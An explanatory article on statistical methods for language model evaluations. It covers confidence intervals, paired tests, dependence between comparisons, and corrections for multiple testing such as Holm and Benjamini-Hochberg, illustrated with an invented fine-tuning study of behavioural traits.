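# Multiple comparisons and non-independence in statistical reporting of language model evaluations

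## What does an evaluation report claim, and how is a claim tested?

A language model evaluation, or eval, is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers, academic groups and government institutes use evals to measure abilities such as mathematics and coding, and behavioural traits such as how often a model flatters its user (sycophancy) or refuses a harmful request. An evaluation report compares the scores of several conditions. A condition is one model version or setup, such as a rival model, a fine-tuned variant or a different prompt. A comparison is a test of the difference between two conditions on one trait or benchmark.

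Multiple comparisons are a problem for such reports because a researcher who tests many differences will find some by luck alone. Non-independence is also a problem, because scores that share a question, a judge or a training run often carry less information than the same number of independent scores.

Many reports do not include enough statistical analysis for either problem to arise. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a software library of the same name, says the dominant practice is to print one accuracy figure per model and declare the higher one better. Its example of a complete claim is that model A beats model B by 3.1 points on 1,319 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.0 and a p-value of 0.002. Understanding that claim requires about half a dozen ideas.

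### Why a score is an estimate

Suppose a model answers 5,000 mathematics questions and gets 65.5% of them right. That figure is exact for those questions, but hardly anyone cares about them for their own sake. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats them as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The score then estimates how the model would do over the whole pool, and another draw of 5,000 would have given a slightly different number. When two models are compared, the winner may therefore just have been lucky in the choice of questions, as Miller's employer, the AI company Anthropic, points out in *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024).

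The answers vary as well, because a language model usually generates text partly at random and can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging the scores of several answers to each question reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

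Even a deterministic model can score differently on a new sample of questions. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. A's count would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 across such samples, so B's two-question lead is weak evidence that B is better.

The larger pool is a fiction, as Miller acknowledges, because nobody draws benchmark questions at random from an infinite supply. Sometimes the fiction is also unnecessary, as with a driving-theory test whose questions are all public. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore separates two targets in *New Report* (February 2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions, and its intervals are wider because they include the variation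 from sampling questions. Two models can differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. Still, a report that describes a model as "better at mathematics" or "more sycophantic" is making a claim about the larger pool, and the tests below treat it that way.

### Testing one difference

Miller's running example is about whether one fictional model, Galleon, is better than another, Dreadnought. On MATH, a real benchmark of mathematics problems, Galleon scores 65.5% and Dreadnought 63.0% on the same 5,000 questions.

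Start with the standard error, the standard deviation that an estimate would show over repetitions of the study. When each answer is simply right or wrong, a score s on n independent questions has a standard error of

√(s(1 − s)/n)

For Galleon this gives √(0.655 × 0.345 / 5,000) = 0.00672, or 0.672 percentage points, and for Dreadnought it gives 0.683 points. (Miller rounds both to 0.7.) The standard error is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

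A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. Galleon's is 65.5 ± 1.3, or 64.2 to 66.8. If the method's assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals built this way over many studies will contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that this does not mean a particular interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

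Dreadnought's interval runs from 61.7 to 64.3, so the two intervals overlap slightly. Two intervals can overlap while the difference between the scores is still statistically significant, and Greenland and colleagues list treating overlap as evidence of a tie among their common misreadings. Comparing the scores requires an interval for the difference itself. If the two scores are independent, their squared standard errors add, so the difference of 2.5 points has a standard error of √(0.672² + 0.683²) = 0.958. The interval for the difference runs from 0.6 to 4.4 and excludes zero.

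The same calculation provides a test of the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the true difference is zero. The observed difference lies 2.5 / 0.958 = 2.61 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.009. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that far from zero, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold.

The 0.9% is not the probability that the two models are equally good, because the calculation assumes that they are. Greenland and colleagues point out that the test also assumes nobody selected the result for display because its p-value was small. An evaluation team that runs a hundred tests and reports only the five with the smallest p-values violates that assumption, even if it computed each p-value correctly.

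Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when p is at or below 0.05, which amounts to checking whether the 95% interval excludes zero. A false positive is a difference declared real when the true difference is zero. At this threshold, 1,000 tests in which the true difference is zero should produce about 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 false positives.

### What pairing adds

The analysis so far ignores the fact that Galleon and Dreadnought answered the same questions. Wang compares this to school exams. If one pupil scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, a difference in difficulty between exams can't explain the gap in their scores.

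A paired test uses this fact by subtracting first and averaging afterwards. On each question, Galleon's score minus Dreadnought's is +1, 0 or −1. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of those 5,000 differences divided by √5,000. Miller also gives a version that needs only summary figures. Write a and b for the two separate standard errors and r for the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. The paired standard error is then

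√(a² + b² − 2rab)

The last term is the variance that pairing removes. Some questions are hard for both models and some are easy for both, so an unusually hard or easy set of questions shifts both scores in the same direction, and much of that shift cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In Miller's example r is 0.50, and the standard error of the difference falls to √(0.672² + 0.683² − 2 × 0.50 × 0.672 × 0.683) = 0.678.

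| Analysis of the 2.5-point difference | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value | Power if the true difference is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate scores | 0.96 | 0.6 to 4.4 | 0.009 | 74% |
| Question-by-question differences | 0.68 | 1.2 to 3.8 | 0.0002 | 96% |

Power, in the last column, is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. If Galleon really leads by 2.5 points, the unpaired test would miss the lead in about 25% of repetitions and the paired test in about 4%. Low power can make honestly conducted studies of the same effect appear to contradict each other. Greenland and colleagues point out that if two studies each have 80% power to detect a real effect, the chance that both find it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

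Pairing here halves the variance (the square of the standard error), so an unpaired comparison would need about 10,000 questions per model to match it. Miller's paper understates the gain in one example, where two models' scores each have variance 1/12 and correlate at 0.5. It reports that pairing reduces the variance from 1/6 to 1/9, a reduction of one third, but its own formula gives 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, a reduction of one half.

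The size of a gap, taken alone, is a poor guide to any of this. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, Dreadnought leads Galleon by 3.1 points, more than Galleon's lead on MATH. Yet the paired standard error is 2.1 points, and the interval for Galleon's score minus Dreadnought's runs from −7.2 to +1.0. The data are compatible with no difference at all. (Miller prints Dreadnought's HumanEval score as 87.7% in one table and 86.7% in another. Only 86.7% fits the stated difference.)

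Pairing also helps with real models, though the benefit can be modest with one answer per question. For typical pairs of models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, Wang puts the smallest significant difference at 11 points unpaired and 8 points paired. It drops to between 2 and 4 points when researchers also average many answers to each question. Averaging helps because pairing cancels only the variation the two models share, and each model's random word choices are separate. Wang's data all come from tests with correct answers, so it is unclear whether trait scores follow the same pattern.

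All these formulas assume that observations are independent, meaning that once we know the overall average, knowing one observation doesn't help us predict another. In a paired test the observations are the differences between the two models' results on each question, so the models may share questions, but the questions must be independent of one another. Violating this assumption can make the standard error too small. For example, if we pasted Galleon's 5,000 results into the spreadsheet a second time, the formula would return √(0.655 × 0.345 / 10,000), or 0.48 points instead of 0.67, even though the copies add no information about Galleon.

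A benchmark that includes five wordings of one question comes close to counting that question five times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which measures changes in models' behavioural traits, deals with paraphrases by resampling whole questions rather than single wordings. Miller's clustered standard errors serve the same purpose.

### A study with nine conditions and twelve traits

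Evaluation reports rarely cover only two models and one benchmark. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, observes that paired and clustered methods already handle two-model comparisons rigorously. Leaderboards and ablation studies (which remove parts of a system to see what each contributes) usually compare more than two models. An invented study will illustrate the difficulties.

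A team makes nine variants of one open model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small dataset. The team trains eight variants on datasets that interest it, one each, and the ninth on neutral data to serve as the baseline.

Using the untouched model as the baseline could mislead, because fine-tuning on almost anything can change a model's behaviour. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of each of three models on data designed to teach nothing in particular, and traits still shifted. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, refused somewhat fewer harmful requests on average after this training. If the invented team compared its results with an untouched baseline, it might credit its datasets with changes that any fine-tuning would have caused.

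The team trains each of the nine conditions five times, using the same five training seeds for every condition. A training seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the order of the data. This gives 9 × 5 = 45 trained models. The team scores them on twelve traits, with 200 prompts for each trait. Each model answers every prompt once, and a single language model, the judge, marks whether each answer shows the trait. This gives 45 × 12 × 200 = 108,000 marked answers.

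The invented team's design is close to current practice. Hunter and colleagues measured 24 traits, with at least 100 test questions on each and a single judge model. They used only one seed for each training run because they had so many runs. The invented team has fewer traits and more seeds.

Its 200 prompts per trait are somewhat few for the formulas above, which assume that averages of many scores follow a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested those formulas on simulated right-or-wrong data with a known accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. They recommend the Wilson interval for a single score, a standard alternative that is more reliable in small samples. The error is probably small at 200 prompts,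 but it makes results look more certain than they are.

Testing each of the eight variants against the baseline on each of the 12 traits takes 8 × 12 = 96 tests. If the team instead tests all nine conditions against each other, there are 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, and 36 × 12 = 432 tests. Suppose the team reports every difference with a p-value at or below 0.05. How many of those differences would have appeared by chance if the eight datasets had no effect beyond that of neutral data?

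A second question is how many independent observations the team has for each test. On any one trait, a condition has 1,000 marked answers, but they come from 200 prompts and five training runs. If 30% of the answers are sycophantic, treating all 1,000 as independent gives a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or 1.4 points. Counting only the 200 prompts gives 3.2 points. Neither calculation accounts for the fact that only five training runs produced all the answers, or that all the other conditions used the same five seeds.

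## How many false findings does chance produce across many conditions and traits?

If none of the eight datasets has any effect beyond that of neutral data, the invented team should still expect about five statistically significant differences from the baseline. To see why, write α for the significance threshold, here 0.05, and m for the number of comparisons in which the true difference is zero. Each of these has a probability α of producing a false positive, so on average it adds α false positives to the total. Averages add up, which gives

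expected number of false positives = m × α

On average, the 96 comparisons with the baseline should produce 96 × 0.05 = 4.8 false positives, and the 432 comparisons among all nine conditions should produce 21.6. These averages hold however the comparisons are related, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. They assume that each test has a true error rate of 5%, so the team will get more false positives if its standard errors are too small.

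The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a family, which is a set of comparisons that researchers want to control together. It does depend on how the tests are related. If they are independent, the chance that all m of them avoid a false positive is 1 − α multiplied by itself m times, so

family-wise error rate = 1 − (1 − α)^m

At a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive in 96 independent comparisons with no real effects is 1 − 0.95^96, or 99.3%. With 432 such comparisons, the chance of having no false positives is about one in four billion.

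*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) warns that if researchers run 20 pairwise tests at this threshold, one is likely to give the wrong answer. One is the average number of wrong answers, and the chance of at least one is 64%. The paper also says that one in 20 of the differences flagged as significant won't be real, which is a different claim and often badly wrong. If 10 of the team's 96 comparisons involve real differences and each test has 80% power, the team will detect about 8 of the 10. The other 86 comparisons will produce about 4.3 false positives, so roughly a third of the team's significant results will be false.

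Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, studied software that rewrites prompts automatically. They tested whether changes in 12 features of a prompt, such as its clarity, were associated with better or worse results on five kinds of task. Of these 60 tests, 11 had p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce 3 on average, so some of the 11 associations are probably real, but the count doesn't show which. Only two remained significant after Gong and Wen corrected for multiple comparisons.

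### Why false positives arrive together

Comparisons in an evaluation report are rarely independent. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions, tested all six pairs without correcting for multiple comparisons, and repeated this 2,000 times. At least one false positive occurred in 19.2% of repetitions, compared with the 26.5% that the formula for independent tests predicts.

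The rate is lower because the pairs share models. If model A does well by chance, it gains on B, C and D at once. Suppose each model's luck is independent and has variance v. Then A − B and A − C each have variance 2v, of which v comes from A, so the two differences have a correlation of v/(2v) = 0.5. (Luck that all four models share cancels, as in any paired comparison.) *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that some correction methods use this correlation between tests.

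Six tests at the 5% level should give an average of 0.3 false positives per repetition, whether or not the tests are independent. If fewer repetitions contain a false positive, those that do must contain more on average. Dividing 0.3 by the share of repetitions with at least one false positive gives an average of 1.1 false positives per affected repetition under independence and 1.6 in the simulation.

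The effect can be much larger in the invented study, where each trait has eight comparisons with one baseline. If the nine conditions have independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the chance of at least one false positive on a given trait is 25%, compared with 34% for eight independent tests. The chance across all twelve traits depends on how the traits' errors are related. The table includes two extremes, one in which these errors are unrelated and one in which they are perfectly correlated, so that the twelve traits amount to a single measurement.

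| Dependence among the 96 tests | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one | Average number when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 4.8 | 99.3% | 4.8 |
| Shared baseline, unrelated traits | 4.8 | 97% | 5.0 |
| Shared baseline, traits that move as one | 4.8 | 25% | 19 |

In the last case, three studies out of four would find nothing, and the fourth would find about 19 significant differences, all of them false. If the tests were independent, a reader could reasonably conclude from 19 differences that the datasets had an effect, because chance would produce 4.8 on average, with a standard deviation of only √(96 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 2.1. Owen (2005), in *Variance of the number of false discoveries*, makes this point about genetic research, where scientists test very large numbers of hypotheses at once. The expected number of false discoveries is easy to obtain,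 but dependence between tests greatly affects the variance, so a formula that assumes independence is inadequate.

### When every variant beats the baseline

Dependence also undermines arguments based only on the direction of the differences. Suppose all eight variants are more sycophantic than the baseline, though none of the differences is significant. The team might conclude that its datasets increase sycophancy, because a fair coin lands heads eight times in a row with probability 1/2^8 = 1/256, or about 0.4%. This calculation treats the eight comparisons as independent.

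The coin calculation is wrong here. All eight variants score above the baseline exactly when the baseline scores lowest of the nine conditions. If the nine conditions are truly equal, each is equally likely to come last (ignoring ties), so the probability is 1/9, or 11%, which is 28 times the coin-flip figure. This calculation assumes only that the conditions differ by luck alone, so it doesn't require a normal curve or an estimate of the correlation.

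The team would presumably have been just as interested if all eight variants had scored below the baseline, and the chance that all eight fall on the same side of it is 2/9, or 22%. If the errors are unrelated across the twelve traits, the chance that all eight variants beat the baseline on at least one trait is 1 − (8/9)^12, or 76%.

The eight comparisons share the baseline's random error. If the team measured the baseline precisely enough to make that error negligible, the comparisons would behave like separate coin flips and 1/256 would be right. This is a good reason to do more training runs for the baseline than for any single variant.

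### Are twelve traits twelve pieces of evidence?

If one dataset raises narcissism, power-seeking and sycophancy, these may not be three independent findings, because Hunter and colleagues found that traits like these tend to move together. They used prompts, examples and training to push three models towards one trait at a time, producing between 73 and 89 altered versions of each model. They then ran a factor analysis on 19 of their traits to look for a few underlying dimensions behind the many measurements.

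Three factors accounted for about half of the variance, and closely matching factors appeared in all three models. One factor groups narcissism, claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk, power-seeking and sycophancy. Another contrasts agreeableness and care for the user with punitiveness. The third groups honesty and humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics.

A trait's loading is its correlation with a factor. Power-seeking loads 0.81 on the first factor and sycophancy loads 0.73, so that factor alone implies a correlation of about 0.81 × 0.73 = 0.59 between them. If both rose, reporting each increase may mean reporting much the same change twice. The 19 traits still shouldn't be treated as only three, because half of the variance lies outside the factors, and two traits, self-preservation and utilitarian ethics, load only weakly on any of them.

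These correlations are between the traits of deliberately altered models, whereas the number of false positives depends on whether the errors in different traits are correlated. In the invented study, each trait has its own 200 prompts, so an unlucky choice of prompts for one trait needn't affect another. However, the same five training runs produce a condition's scores on all twelve traits. If one run happens to yield an unusually grandiose model, its scores for power-seeking and sycophancy could both rise by chance. Hunter and colleagues trained each altered version only once, so their data can't show how often this happens.

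Ability benchmarks overlap too. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measure the overlap with a quantity they call effective dimensionality. They split the variation in models' scores into uncorrelated axes with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and compute

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The effective dimensionality equals 1 if all the variation lies along one axis, and k if it is spread evenly over k axes. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, reports six benchmark scores per model. Across 4,576 models, these scores had an effective dimensionality of 1.7. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96. Two benchmarks with that correlation and equal variances have an effective dimensionality of 2² / (1.96² + 0.04²) = 1.04, so winning on both is little more evidence of breadth than winning on one.

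1.7 is not a suitable replacement for m in the false-positive formulas, though. Sha and Zhao describe their measure as a screening statistic and warn against reading it as a literal count. BBH and MMLU-Pro also consist of different questions, so chance in the selection of questions can produce a false positive on one without affecting the other.

### Comparisons that nobody reports

The formulas apply to every comparison the researchers made, including those they left out of the report. A table that ranks nine models shows eight gaps between neighbours, but it implies 36 pairwise comparisons. Chandrahas uses such a ranking as an example and corrects for all 36. Gong and Wen's results table includes only 10 of their 12 prompt features, so a reader counting its cells would find 50 tests. They state that they ran 60 and correct for all of them.

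Analyses that researchers tried and dropped are harder to count. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed the danger by producing an absurd result from real data. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger by birth date than the others (p = 0.040).

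Simmons and his co-authors then simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect for each of several liberties that researchers commonly take. Each experiment began with 20 observations per condition. They counted an experiment as a false positive if any of the permitted analyses reached p < 0.05.

| Liberty taken by the researcher | Equivalent in a language model evaluation | False positives |
|---|---|---|
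| Test two outcomes (correlated at 0.5) and their average | Two sycophancy scores and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per condition if the first test fails | More prompts after a near miss | 7.7% |
| Try the analysis with and without gender | Adjusting for answer length, or not | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and choose which to report | Leaving out a variant that spoils the trend | 12.6% |
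| All four | All four | 60.7% |

The exact rates depend on the simulated design and wouldn't apply to an evaluation with thousands of answers. But an evaluation team has all of these choices and more, such as rewording the judge's instructions or excluding answers that the judge found hard to classify.

The same problem can arise when a researcher runs only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better at mathematics when the problems concern healthcare or the military. If the expected pattern appears only among men, the researcher could say that men are more ideological, or if only among women, that women are perhaps more sensitive to context. Either result would support the theory and take only one test to find. But different data would have led to a different test, so the true chance of a false positive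 is above 5%.

The invented team could do this without noticing. It might expect a dataset of flattering book reviews to increase sycophancy, then find that the overall score hardly changes but sycophancy rises on prompts where users share their own writing. That rise makes sense given the dataset, so the team tests those prompts and reports the result. If the rise had appeared on prompts about politics instead, the team could have explained that too.

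Gelman and Loken admit that it may seem unfair to criticise researchers for tests they would have run on data they never saw. They answer that anyone who uses p-values has already accepted this reasoning. A p-value refers to imagined repetitions of the study, so it depends on what the researchers would have done in each of them. The argument seems right to me only in that anyone who uses p-values must accept it, and the criticism does not apply to a team that fixed its analysis in advance.

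### Why the differences that pass are too large

Reporting only significant differences also distorts the size of real effects. Suppose each comparison has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so a difference must exceed 1.96 × 2 = 3.9 points in either direction to be significant. If the true difference is 2 points, an accurate estimate will not be significant. The report will include only estimates that chance has inflated to about twice the true difference or more, plus a few that point in the wrong direction. The following figures assume normally distributed errors.

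| True difference | Chance of a significant result | Average size of the significant differences, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 4.7 points |
| 2 points | 17% | 5.0 points |
| 5.6 points | 80% | 6.3 points |

The exaggeration is modest when power is high and severe when it is low. A reader who sees a significant difference of 5 points can't tell from its size whether the true difference is 2 points or zero. Relatedly, Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and precise measurements.

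A stricter threshold reduces false positives but makes this bias worse. If a difference had to exceed 3.5 standard errors, about what the simplest correction requires for 96 comparisons, a true difference of 5.6 points would pass only 24% of the time, and the estimates that passed would average 8.2 points. To estimate the size of an effect it selected this way, the team needs new training runs and new prompts, and it must report the new estimate whether or not it is significant.

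## Which correction suits which claim?

A correction for multiple comparisons raises the evidence needed to call each difference real, and how strict it should be depends on the claim. A team claiming that its list of findings probably contains no false positives needs a stricter correction than one offering a list of leads, a few of which may be wrong.

Suppose the invented team compares its eight variants with the baseline on sycophancy and gets these p-values, in ascending order:

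0.001, 0.007, 0.012, 0.018, 0.030, 0.041, 0.20, 0.60

Six of them are below 0.05. The common corrections keep between one and five.

### Limiting the chance of any false positive

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold α by the number of comparisons m, and a difference counts as significant if its p-value is at or below α/m. For eight comparisons, the corrected threshold is 0.05/8 = 0.00625, so only the smallest p-value passes.

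Testing each of the eight comparisons at a threshold of 0.00625 keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and eight chances of 0.00625 add up to 0.05. This bound holds however the tests are related.

The sum is exact only if no two false positives can occur together. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) points out that independent tests nearly meet this condition when each false positive is rare. For 96 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05/96, the chance of at least one false positive is 4.9%, close to the sum of 5%. Bonferroni is needlessly strict only when the tests are strongly and positively related. If the team's twelve traits were really one measurement, its 96 tests would amount to eight, and the chance of a false positive would be at most 8 × 0.05/96,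 or 0.4%.

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, found a way to detect more differences with the same guarantee:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is larger than that, stop and declare nothing.
3. Otherwise declare that difference real and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after with α/(m − 2), and so on.
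4. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, and declare nothing from there on.

In the example, 0.001 is below the first threshold of 0.00625, and 0.007 is below the second, 0.05/7 = 0.00714. The third p-value, 0.012, exceeds 0.05/6 = 0.00833, so the team stops with two significant differences.

The threshold can loosen while the chance of any false positive stays at or below 5%. Suppose the true difference is zero in k of the m comparisons. By the Bonferroni argument, there is at most a 5% chance that any of those k has a p-value at or below α/k. If none does, then when the team first reaches one of them, at least k comparisons are still on the list, so the threshold is at most α/k and the team stops before making a false positive.

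Holm gives an example of ten tests in which the true effect is zero in four, 3 standard errors in two and 6 standard errors in four. Bonferroni detects both 3-standard-error effects 43.9% of the time, compared with 56.5% for Holm's procedure. Holm's procedure does better because it detects the four largest effects early and then corrects for fewer remaining tests.

Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's method uniformly better than Bonferroni and suggest that researchers neglected it because Holm described it in terms of rejecting hypotheses. They present it as an adjustment to p-values instead. The team multiplies its smallest p-value by 8, the next by 7, and so on, then raises any result lower than the one before it to match. The first three adjusted values are 0.008, 0.049 and 0.072, which readers can compare directly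 with 0.05.

The one advantage Bonferroni keeps is that it also gives confidence intervals that simultaneously contain their true values at least 95% of the time. In a family of eight comparisons, each interval extends 2.73 standard errors either side of the estimate. Holm shows that his procedure can't make these intervals narrower. If a report gives Holm-adjusted p-values next to ordinary 95% intervals, some intervals will exclude zero for differences that the report calls non-significant.

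"Any dependence" refers to dependence between tests. Each p-value must still be correct by itself, and underestimated standard errors inflate the false positive rate by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. If the team's standard errors should be 1.4 times as large as they are, a test at the 0.05 level would produce about three times as many false positives as it should, while a test at 0.05/96 would produce about 25 times as many.

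### Limiting the share of false findings

Avoiding even one false positive can be too strict an aim. If the team is choosing which variants to study further, it may accept one false lead in twenty to find more real effects. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the differences declared real. If no true differences exist, every declared difference is false, and this rate equals the family-wise error rate. Otherwise it is smaller, so controlling only this rate can give a test more power.

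Their procedure also starts by sorting the p-values:

1. Give the i-th smallest p-value the threshold i × α/m.
2. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its own threshold.
3. Declare that difference real, along with every difference that has a smaller p-value.

The fifth p-value, 0.030, is below its threshold of 5 × 0.05/8 = 0.03125. The sixth, 0.041, exceeds 0.0375, and the last two also exceed their thresholds, so the team declares five differences real. Unlike Holm's method, this procedure doesn't stop at the first p-value above its threshold. If the fourth p-value had been 0.026, above its threshold of 0.025, the team would still have declared that difference real because the fifth p-value was below its own threshold.

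The 5% is an average over repetitions of the study. More than 5% of the findings in a particular report can be false, because false positives can still occur together.

Benjamini and Hochberg's proof requires the tests with no true difference to be independent. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extends the proof to a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a high result on one test never makes high results on the others less likely. According to the paper, this covers comparisons of many treatments with a single control, like the team's eight tests. But two-sided tests don't automatically meet the condition, and comparisons among all pairs break it. For example, if condition B scores too low by luck, A − B rises and B − C falls, so those two differences are negatively correlated, at −0.5.

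For other kinds of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli offer a stricter version, which divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. This divisor is 2.72 for eight comparisons and 5.15 for 96.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.0023 |
| 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.0125 | 0.0046 |
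| 0.012 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 | 0.0069 |
| 0.018 | 0.00625 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | 0.0092 |
| 0.030 | 0.00625 | 0.0125 | 0.03125 | 0.0115 |
| 0.041 | 0.00625 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 | 0.0138 |
| 0.20 | 0.00625 | 0.0250 | 0.04375 | 0.0161 |
| 0.60 | 0.00625 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0184 |
| Differences declared real | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Benjamini-Yekutieli does poorly here because all its thresholds are below Holm's, even though Holm's guarantee is stronger and also holds under any dependence. It becomes more useful in large families with many real effects. With 96 comparisons, its thresholds are higher than Holm's from the 6th-smallest p-value to the 91st.

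The choice between Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg matters a lot in large families of tests. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) measured whether language models explain people's successes and failures by internal causes (effort and ability) or external ones (difficulty and luck). For one model, Aya-Expanse-8B, they ran 600 tests across nationalities, of which 478 were significant without correction, 472 with Benjamini-Hochberg and 372 with Holm. So many p-values were small that the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold rose to 472 × 0.05/600 = 0.039, close to the uncorrected 0.05. Holm's procedure stopped at a threshold of 0.05/228, or about 0.0002.

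Neither count measures bias between nationalities, because each test compared one group's score with zero, the score of a model that favours internal and external causes equally. A model that credited everyone's success to effort would get significant results for every nationality while treating them all alike. To show that a model treats groups differently, researchers must test the differences between groups, because correcting the tests against zero for multiple comparisons doesn't change what they measure.

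### Tests designed for one baseline or for all pairs

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections use only a list of p-values, while two older tests take into account what the team knows about how its comparisons are related.

Dunnett's test compares many variants with one baseline. Holm, citing Dunnett's 1955 paper, describes it as the common choice for this problem when observations are normally distributed. The team divides each variant's difference from the baseline by its standard error, then compares all eight results with a single critical value, set so that the largest result would exceed it in only 5% of studies if no variant truly differed from the baseline. Because the eight differences share a baseline, this critical value is lower than Bonferroni's.

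Tukey's test does the same for all pairs. Its critical value is based on the gap that chance would produce between the highest and lowest scores if all conditions were equally good. If the observed gap between the highest and lowest scores is not significant, no other pair can differ significantly.

The table shows how many standard errors from zero a difference must be to be statistically significant. It assumes normally distributed errors, equal amounts of data for every condition and precisely known standard errors.

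| Comparisons among nine conditions | Number | Bonferroni | Designed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight variants against the baseline, one trait | 8 | 2.73 | 2.65 (Dunnett) |
| All pairs, one trait | 36 | 3.20 | 3.10 (Tukey) |
| Eight variants against the baseline, twelve traits | 96 | 3.47 | |
| All pairs, twelve traits | 432 | 3.86 | |

The gains over Bonferroni are small, and choosing the right set of comparisons matters much more. If the team only cares about differences from the baseline but runs Tukey's test on all pairs, it raises the threshold for significance from 2.65 to 3.10 standard errors. With a standard error of 2 points, a variant would have to differ from the baseline by 6.2 points instead of 5.3.

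Both tests also rest on assumptions that the general methods avoid. Mandujano Reyes warns that Tukey's guarantee is exact only when every model has the same amount of data and the errors are independent with equal variance. Otherwise it is an approximation, and Holm or Bonferroni is safer. The classical form of Dunnett's test also requires equal variances and equal amounts of data. Modern software can handle a baseline with more training runs than the variants, but the standard version doesn't account for training seeds shared by all the conditions. (Resampling methods can preserve that dependence.)

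### Does an omnibus test need to come first?

An omnibus test checks a single null hypothesis, that all the conditions are equal. The usual version for models that share questions is a repeated-measures analysis of variance. It computes

F = (variation between models) / (residual variation)

where each kind of variation is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom. The residual is what remains after removing each model's average and each question's difficulty. If all the models are equally good, F should be close to 1. A large F is evidence that some of them differ, but it doesn't identify which.

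Mandujano Reyes recommends running this omnibus test first and comparing pairs, with a correction, only if it is significant. In his simulation of four equally good models, the test gave a false positive 5.2% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The correction is essential because the omnibus test provides this protection only when all the models are equal. Suppose eight of the nine conditions are equal and the ninth is much worse. The omnibus test will almost certainly be significant. If the team then tests the 28 pairs of equal conditions without correction, it will get 1.4 false positives on average, and at least one in about half of such studies.

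A team that corrects its pairwise comparisons with Holm or Tukey doesn't need the omnibus test to guard against false positives, because those methods already control the family-wise error rate. Requiring a significant omnibus result as well can only remove findings. The omnibus test is most useful when the claim is general, for example that the choice of training data affects sycophancy at all.

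The evaluma package, which compares models across datasets, always begins with the Friedman test, an omnibus test that uses the models' ranks instead of their scores. It then applies the Nemenyi test to all pairs, or Holm's correction if the user has named a reference model.

Mandujano Reyes applied the whole sequence to real data. He compared six open models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. He chose models with similar scores, from 23.8% to 29.1%. The omnibus test gave F = 4.45 and p = 0.0005, and the Friedman test gave the same p-value. An analysis that ignored the fact that the models answered the same questions gave a much weaker result, F = 2.90 and p = 0.013.

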